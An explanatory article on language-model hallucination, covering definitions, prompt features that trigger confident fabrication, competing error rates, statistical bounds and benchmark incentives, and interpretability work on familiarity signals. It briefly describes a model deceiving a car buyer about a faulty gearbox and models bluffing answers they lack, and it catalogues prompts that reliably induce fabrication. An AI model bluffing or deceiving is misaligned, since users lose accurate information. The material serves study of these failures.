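# Prompts that make language models fabricate: unfamiliar questions, impossible premises and unstable personas

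## What counts as a confident fabrication, and what counts as a trigger

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in fluent prose that is sometimes false. Researchers call this hallucination. A particularly troublesome form is the confident fabrication, in which a model invents names, dates, quotations or references without warning that they may be wrong. Some prompts (the text a user gives the model) lead to fabrications far more often than others. These include questions about obscure or non-existent things, questions based on a false assumption, impossible tasks, and instructions to play a part.

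Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible title with a university and a year, and none had the title or the year right.

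### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Models that "reason" before answering generate their reasoning the same way. Unless a developer attaches a tool such as web search, the model doesn't look anything up.

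Models usually pick each token by sampling, which involves chance. A token with a probability of 30% is picked about three times in ten, and a setting called temperature makes improbable tokens more or less likely. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, as the three birthdays show.

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly. Pretraining favours true statements only to the extent that they are also likely.

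In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, on ratings that people or other models give to its answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check. This stage strongly influences how the model responds to users, including whether it answers a doubtful question, hedges or declines.

### Fabrication and its neighbours

A hallucination is output that states something not supported by facts about the world or by the text the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. The term later came to cover false statements about the world in general.

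*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a survey by Maleki and colleagues that found no consistent definition of "hallucination" across fourteen bibliographic databases. It also reports a philosophical objection to the word, that a hallucinating person misperceives something, whereas a language model is indifferent to truth. The objection has some force, but the word is still in common use.

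A definition that mentions "the world" must specify which world. Suppose a passage in the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, when a user asks where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues, who use this example, conclude that any test of hallucination must specify a reference world, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for deciding which source takes precedence when two conflict. For most prompts that lead to fabrications, the reference is the real world, as recorded in an encyclopaedia, a library catalogue or a software registry.

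In a confident fabrication, the model invents specifics and gives no warning. The term is narrower than hallucination and excludes several kinds of false or unsupported output.

Ordinary errors are slips in handling material that the model has. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. This is a hallucination in the broad sense, but the model miscounted letters that were in the prompt and did not invent a person, event or document. The distinction is not sharp, because a wrong birthday is also just a wrong number, although the model cannot work out a birthday from the question.

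A model that repeats a popular misconception, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, is reproducing a claim from its training data. TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, consists of questions that invite such repetition. Researchers disagree about whether this is hallucination. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the Great Wall claim as an example of one. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, hold that an answer consistent with the training data is not a hallucination even when it is false. On their view, a model whose training text ends in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics.

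Lying, on the usual account, requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Suppose a prompt asks a model to sell a used car and hide its faulty gearbox, and the model assures the buyer that the gearbox is sound. That is deception, and it does not come from ignorance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of detectors that look for deception in a model's internal activity, also separates deception from ignorance. Its prompts cover sixteen kinds of deception, with hallucination, ignorance and role-play among the non-deceptive controls. But one of the sixteen is bluffing, and Kalai and colleagues compare fabricated answers to students' bluffs in written exams. If a model answers despite an internal signal that it lacks the answer, its fabrication is close to deception.

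The definition that Liu and colleagues propose has the same difficulty. Under their formula, an output is a hallucination if it contains any claim that is false in the reference world. Their discussion, however, excludes cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound sure, which they call an "incentive error". The invented birthdays are hallucinations under the formula, but this exclusion may apply to them, and nobody can tell from the replies alone whether it does. Confident fabrication, by contrast, is defined only by the text, so it can be measured, but it doesn't separate bluffs from honest mistakes.

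Fiction on request is the easiest case to exclude, because a user who asks for a short biography of an imaginary Victorian botanist wants invented dates and discoveries. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 10,923 prompts run on fourteen models, leaves out creative tasks for this reason. It also leaves out tasks that call for opinion or hyperbole.

### Three meanings of "confident"

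"Confident" can describe the tone of an answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that hallucination should mean only confident incorrectness, because a hedged answer at least gives the reader a cue to check it. Only 35% of the 91 papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

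"Confident" can also refer to the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Chatbot users normally don't see this number. It is also hard to interpret, because it applies to a string of tokens rather than a claim. If a model splits its probability among five wordings of the same fact, each wording may get a low probability.

Finally, a confident answer may be one that the model repeats on every try. The birthdays fail this test completely, although each one alone is stated as flatly as a known fact. But some fabrications are consistent. *OSCAR* (2026) ran several generation chains in parallel on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions across a whole answer instead of writing from left to right. Between 9% and 20% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, showed no disagreement among the chains. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of truth, at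 least in that model.

How confident an answer sounds depends partly on whether the prompt allows the model to express doubt. Kim and colleagues asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions in many paraphrases, and classified the questions the models first got wrong. If some paraphrase or setting recovered the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never hedged, they called it a confabulation. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When they added an instruction inviting the model to write "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

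That effect is large, but the labelling magnifies it, because a single hedged reply under any of the conditions moves a question out of the confabulation group. The 62% matters more for the study of prompts, because it shows that in most of these errors the model could give the right answer under another wording or setting. A false answer therefore does not by itself show that the model lacked the knowledge.

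In "confident fabrication", "confident" refers to tone. A response that declines to give the requested answer is an abstention, whether it says "I don't know", corrects the question's premise or asks for clarification. Hedged guesses ("I am not sure, but maybe 1847") are neither abstentions nor confident fabrications, because they give an answer but warn that it may be wrong. Studies classify these guesses differently, and Kim and colleagues group them with abstentions.

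### Sorting answers, causes and prompts

Most classifications of hallucination sort the outputs. The oldest division separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Another common scheme, from a survey by Huang and colleagues, separates factuality (whether the output agrees with the world) from faithfulness (whether it agrees with the instructions and the supplied text). *HAD* (2025) expands this scheme into eleven fine-grained categories.

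Researchers define these labels differently. Bang and colleagues keep the intrinsic and extrinsic pair but redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data, and they treat factuality as a separate problem that needs its own tests. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, so what they call an extrinsic hallucination may be only a factual error under Bang and colleagues' definition.

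Other classifications sort fabrications by cause. Cossio lists 21 factors, of which four concern the training data, fourteen the model and three the prompt. The prompt factors are adversarial prompts that contain fabricated details, models' tendency to confirm what the user implies, and poorly structured prompts. This is a thin account of the prompt's role, given how strongly it can affect the result.

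Ravichander and colleagues classify errors by cause more exactly, based on what the training data contained. In a type A error, the data contained the correct fact but the model still got it wrong. In a type B error, the data contained the false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context. An answer can be both type A and type B. In a type C error, the data contained neither the correct nor the incorrect fact, and the model over-generalised. The researchers use "fabrication" only for type C, which is narrower than the definition above.

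The type of error in the case studies varied by subject. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the training text (type A). When models imported software packages that do not exist, the names often appeared in the training text, for instance as private modules inside a project (type B). This was true of 21 of the 29 packages that Llama-3-70B invented. These attributions are approximate because only one of the eight models in the package study, OLMo, has public training data. For the others, the researchers searched public collections of web text instead.

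Sorting by prompt requires no access to training data, and it suits users, who see the question before the answer. Evidence also suggests that the prompt matters across models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming prompts in 24 subcategories. Every model hallucinated on eleven of the prompts, and none did on ten others. Across all models, prompts about non-existent packages in npm, the JavaScript registry, produced fabrications 94% of the time, compared with 33% for prompts about non-existent Java interfaces.

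A trigger is a feature of a prompt that raises the rate of fabrication compared with a matched prompt that lacks it, so a high rate alone does not identify one. The gap between 94% and 33% shows that the kind of prompt matters, but JavaScript packages and Java interfaces differ in too many ways to show which feature causes the gap. A better comparison changes only one feature. For example, one of the prompts used by Ravichander and colleagues asks about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. A matched prompt would ask in the same words about Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton. If a model invents details for 40% of impossible meetings and 5% of real ones, the impossible pairing raises the rate by 35 percentage points for that model and those settings.

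Triggers can make a model fabricate even when it knows the answer, as well as when it doesn't. *HACK* (2025) describes settings that induce hallucinations on questions whose answers the model encodes. One of these settings assigns the model a persona. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that unfamiliar prompts, long contexts and explicit personas reliably induced hallucinations in earlier work, but cautions that many of these set-ups are adversarial or unlike normal use.

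Triggers can be provisionally grouped into rare or non-existent subjects, false premises (including anachronisms), meaningless questions, impossible tasks and assigned roles. An example of a non-existent subject is the "Krasnov Effect" in quantum mechanics, which appears in one of the 22 prompts on fictitious entities in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026). The list excludes answers that change when a prompt is repeated, because they are a sign of fabrication rather than a feature of the prompt. The categories overlap. Nietzsche's meeting with Watt, for example, is a non-existent event, a false premise and an anachronism, and a request for two continents whose names contain the letter "v" is both a false premise and an impossible task.

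### The competing rates

Suppose a model faces 100 answerable questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate of wrong answers can be any of three figures:

- 10% of all questions (10 out of 100), which is how often a user meets a false answer.
- 14% of the questions it attempted (10 out of 70), which is the chance that an answer, once given, is false.
- 25% of the questions it did not get right (10 out of 40), which is how often it answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer.

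Published benchmarks use "hallucination rate" for different measures in this list. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its two rates, which makes that rate the 14% kind. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses the 25% kind, which divides incorrect answers by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, kept that formula in the version it launched in October 2026. The formula isolates a model's readiness to guess, but it can mislead anyone who takes it for the frequency of false answers, because a model with 97 right answers, three wrong ones and no abstentions scores 100%.

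The choice can reverse a ranking of models. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and reported how often each model refused and how often it was wrong when it answered. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Refused | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83% | 48% | 8% | 9% |
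| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 57% | 27% | 12% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% | 91% |

GPT-4o looks slightly better than the smallest Llama model in the second column and about ten times worse in the last. GPT-4o also answered 53% of the questions correctly, against 9% for the small model, which avoided errors mostly by not answering. These models are from 2024, but any model's error rate means little unless the share of abstentions is reported with it.

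Unanswerable questions are simpler because every attempt to supply the requested answer is wrong, so the rate is the share of questions that the model did not decline. The rate per attempted question is useless here. Ravichander and colleagues report it as a hallucination score, and on their 1,500 impossible meetings it is 1.00 for all fourteen models. Their response ratio, the share of prompts that the model did not decline, runs from 0 for GPT-4 to 0.87 for Alpaca 7B. They combine the two measures in a utility score, in which a model earns credit for correct content where an answer exists and for abstaining where none does. On the impossible meetings, another language model judged whether each response declined. It agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

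Errors in long answers can be counted by claim or by response, and the choice can change which model does better. OpenAI measured both in ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. It found that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

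## Why a model answers when it does not know

Kalai and colleagues offer two explanations of why a model that lacks a fact often invents one instead of saying so. Pretraining makes invented answers probable, and the tests developers use to compare finished models reward them. The argument appeared in September 2025, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised it for *Nature* and added experiments.

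A model's training text may give many people's birthdays but not a particular person's. In ordinary text, a date nearly always follows the words "was born on", so a well-trained base model puts most of its probability on dates. It has no information favouring one date over another, so it spreads that probability thinly across the year. Sampling then picks a single date, and the reader can't see that many other dates were about as likely.

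### Generating valid text and recognising it

The formal argument compares writing with checking. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A classifier has to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a text if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible erroneous texts, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

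error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an erroneous text, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, but the text appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|). Each such text therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model's total probability below this cut-off matches the share of real text there. Because there are few valid texts below the cut-off, they account for only a little of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

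The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the share of real text that falls above it. A similar check on a weather forecaster would compare the average forecast chance of rain with the fraction of days on which it rains. Pretraining should make δ small, because if the model gave these texts too much or too little probability, scaling it down or up would improve the model's predictions, and training would tend to make that change. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero, so a small δ doesn't require knowledge.

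In the birthday case, one date is correct, "I don't know" also counts as valid, and 364 dates are wrong. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the year gives each date 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and mislabels half the test. The formula doubles that 50% and subtracts 2/364, which gives a minimum error rate of 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

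Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model can learn to tell "greetings" from "greatings", so the misclassification rate is low and the formula permits a low error rate.

### Facts that appear once

Knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help anyone predict the next one. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate depends on how many the training text leaves out, and the facts that appear exactly once provide an estimate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of this result, without prompts or the option of abstaining. The 2025 version includes both and makes these assumptions:

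- Each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the answers to other questions.
- The training data contain no errors, though they may contain "I don't know".
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training data.

Let N be the number of training examples, and let the singleton rate be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

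error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

If the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data, the singleton rate is 20%. The term 2/364 subtracts about half a percentage point and the term in N about one and a half, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does nearly this well, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. Their rule of thumb, that a singleton rate of 20% means errors on at least 20% of questions, leaves out the correction terms, which matter when data are scarce. With a million statements the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees no minimum above zero.

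The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many others are missing. The model need not get the ones that appear once wrong, since it could memorise them all. Deleting one of the 100 million statements at random would have a 20% chance of removing a person's birthday from the data entirely. A new question from the same source is in much the same position, so about 20% of new questions concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on this reasoning, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass.

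A model could avoid the bound by memorising every birthday in the data and answering "I don't know" about everyone else. It would make no errors but would be badly calibrated, because real text gives dates for those other people and the model assigns those dates no probability. Its δ would be about 20%, which reduces the bound to zero.

The result fits the familiar pattern that models rarely get national capitals wrong, because each capital appears many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns, which they say largely corroborates the relationship between fabrication, singleton rate and calibration.

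References to books and articles fit this explanation less well. Authors' web pages, curricula vitae and other papers repeat them, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing them. These errors are consistent with a lower bound, but the bound doesn't explain this important class of fabrications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such facts less well than a database does. A weak model can also err where the pattern is simple. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so they couldn't use a pronoun at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If the two sentences are equally common, any such model is wrong at least half the time.

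The assumption about where questions come from matters most for prompts that trigger fabrication. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and users' questions, as a separate source of error. Their example is asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may answer wrongly because that wording is rare in the training data. A question about a non-existent physical effect is even further from the training data. The theorem gives an average over ordinary questions, so it does not provide a rate for that one.

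### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and the name of an investment fund.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they do not know because developers choose between models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point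 scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 and a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

They propose a penalty for errors, stated in the question itself. The test specifies a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t). A model that is right with probability c can expect c − (1−c) × t/(1−t) points from answering, which is positive only if c is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so an answer given with 60% confidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and abstaining is better. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

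| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national examinations use or have used them. The new element is telling the model the penalty, so that it can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when errors are heavily penalized.

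A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much a prompt's instructions can affect whether a model answers or abstains. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%.

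When told to guess, GPT-5-mini went from answering a fifth of the questions wrongly to answering three-quarters wrongly, with no change to the model or the questions. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, so most of its abstentions had been sensible. An instruction to guess is therefore a powerful trigger by the definition used here.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stating a penalty would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The method reduced errors in all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), but it also lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61 and Grok 4 from 0.49 to 0.36. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a penalty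 of 1, the method raised all four scores, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

These results support the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution. They don't show how much of today's fabrication such scores have caused, because the experiment didn't compare versions of the same model trained under different marking schemes. Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour only partly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking method, so they would have done better by declining every question.

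### Signals of familiarity inside the model

To abstain sensibly, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

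Researchers asked language models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four subjects, some features in the middle layers were active almost exclusively on known names, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" (given as a Beatles song), while another responded to the real names.

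Ferrando and colleagues next intervened on these features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names. To strengthen a feature, they added its signal to the model's activity at the end of the name and at the markers that close the user's question. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and it also made the model decline a separate question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, without the intervention but invented facts about him with it. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could produce the "unknown" signal, refusals fell sharply. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

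Part of the mechanism involves attention, which lets a model draw information from earlier tokens. Some components of Gemma normally attend to a name and retrieve facts associated with it. They attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to known names too. The feature therefore hinders fact retrieval as well as encouraging refusal.

The researchers had found these features with tools trained on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. It seems that pretraining creates the signal of familiarity and post-training connects it to refusal. However, the interventions added a signal about twice the size of the model's normal activity at those layers, so they show what the features can do, but not how often the features determine whether the model refuses in ordinary use.

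*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. It describes a circuit (a group of connected features) that is active by default and leads the model to say it can't answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this circuit and let the model answer.

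This suggests how some fabrications arise. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the particular fact the user wants. If this account is right, a half-familiar subject should be more likely to cause a fabrication than a wholly unfamiliar one. It might also explain why a model could answer a question about a meeting between two famous people who never met, since both names are familiar. This last explanation is an inference, because the features in these studies respond to names and not to relations between them.

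Independent replication is still limited. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares completions of "plays the sport of" for Michael Jordan and for an invented Michael Batkin. Gemma gave basketball a probability of 72.8% for Jordan. For Batkin, its top choice was golf at only 12.1%, a small example of the spread of probabilities that the statistical argument predicts. Adding Jordan's features at double strength to the Batkin prompt raised basketball from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top choice. But these features were specific to Jordan, so the intervention may only have inserted facts about him. The experiment also tested sentence completion rather than refusal, so it provides little evidence for the default-refusal circuit.

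### Whether "guess" is a better word

If a model gives a likely date because a blank would score nothing, it seems more accurate to say that the model is guessing, like a student in an exam, than that it is hallucinating. The comparison explains why the answers are plausible and specific. It also correctly predicts that instructions about scoring will change how often a model answers, as they did with GPT-5-mini.

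But a student who guesses usually knows they are guessing. Any comparable awareness in a model depends on its internal signals, which are imperfect. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for internal features that predict, before a chat model answers, whether its answer will be correct. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the best feature in an earlier Gemma model would rank the pair correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. When they asked the newer Gemma models whether they were sure they knew an unknown name, the models leaned towards "yes".

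All four frontier models scored below zero when the penalties for wrong answers were stated, which is further evidence against the view that their guessing is purely strategic. A strategic guesser with accurate estimates of its chances would decline whenever the odds were poor, so it would not expect a negative score. Either the models' estimates were inaccurate, they did not follow the penalty rule, or both.

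"Confabulation" is the main alternative term. In psychiatry it means producing false memories with no intention to deceive, often in patients who are unaware of the gap in their memory. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that are arbitrary or inconsistent when the question is repeated. The word suits cases where a familiar name switches off the refusal, because the signal of ignorance is then missing. If the signal is present and the model answers anyway, "guess" is more accurate.

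### Base models and trained abstention

The statistical bound applies to chatbots, the models people mostly use, only as far as they remain calibrated. Base models are often calibrated. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. Losing calibration can be an improvement here, since a model that declines every question it can't answer no longer matches the distribution of ordinary text. The bound therefore explains where the tendency to fabricate comes from, but it doesn't predict any chatbot's error rate.

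Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication is not inevitable, because models can abstain. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, but it would be of little use. They also cite theoretical work by others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

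Developers already train models to abstain. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues cite, states that training data encouraging refusals improved the model's factuality scores. The difference between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini is consistent with this, though the two models differ in other respects. Such training also makes a model withhold some correct answers, and how many depends on how well it can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Web search reduces the number of gaps in what a model can answer, but when the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing over abstaining.

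## Questions about rare facts and things that do not exist

The statistical argument covers questions that come from the same source as the training data, but many prompts that lead to fabrications come from elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the examples a model learned from. A photograph of a lorry is out-of-distribution for a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. It is harder to say what is out-of-distribution for a language model whose training text covers much of the web.

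A question can be unfamiliar to a model because its subject is obscure. A painting that has hung only in a local gallery may appear on one web page or none. A question about a well-known subject can also have an unfamiliar form, like the question about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead. Or the question may be about an event that happened after the training text ends. Training data that stop in December can't include the result of an election held the following March.

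Rewording may fix an oddly phrased question, and a model can learn to give users its knowledge cutoff date. Obscure subjects are harder to handle because their names may look just like names that are common in the model's training data. Names of things that don't exist often do too, since people usually make them up from familiar parts.

Researchers can seldom check directly whether a subject is out of distribution, because most developers keep their training data secret. Bang and colleagues built HalluLens largely from Wikipedia articles, assuming that most models have trained on them. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object that a long answer may draw on other sources, so a conflict with Wikipedia doesn't prove a conflict with the training data. For rare subjects, they use research papers with few citations and works by little-known artists.

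Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, count how often a name appears in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Dolma is the training text of OLMo-7B, one of the models they tested, but it only approximates the training text of the others. Dolma ends in 2023, and a search for an exact phrase misses translations and changes in word order.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) described three fallbacks that models use when they lack the knowledge to answer: repeating the same words in a loop, producing degenerate text, and hallucinating. Within a family of models, those with more parameters, more training text or training in following instructions looped less and hallucinated more. Better models therefore made errors that were harder to notice, since an invented date is less obvious than a repeated sentence. Later tests mostly measure how often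 models abstain instead.

### Difficult questions about real things

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests what models can recall without tools. Its questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis doesn't select them by how rarely the answers appear online, so the benchmark measures difficulty, and rarity is probably a large part of that.

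The original version had 6,000 questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because of these changes, and scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

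The main *AA-Omniscience* score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, with abstentions counting as zero. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models were more likely to answer correctly than to hallucinate. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The revision made the test harder for most models, so the improvement is probably real.

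These leaders have similar scores, but Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers and more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's hallucination rate, again as a share of the questions it didn't get right, is 11%. Combined with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left more than a third unanswered or only partly answered. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly two-thirds. Users who can check the answers might prefer Fable because it supplies more correct ones. For users who can't, Carbon is more suitable, since only about 7% of its attempted answers were wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable's.

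Gemini 4 Carbon's top score of 54 shows large gaps in what the model can recall, which is a different failing from making things up. About 37 of the 46 points it missed came from questions it didn't fully answer, and only about nine came from errors. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), however, treated the score as evidence that even the best models are far from reliable.

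A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little, as the smallest Llama model did in HalluLens. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. On the older version, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported a record low of 22% for Grok 4.20, which trailed the leading models on general ability.

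### Long answers with citations

Short questions have become less useful for testing models that can search the web. GPT-5-thinking with search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, and about 3% of that benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong. Fan and colleagues therefore test long answers in three-turn conversations. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads the conversation and writes the two follow-up questions, each with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

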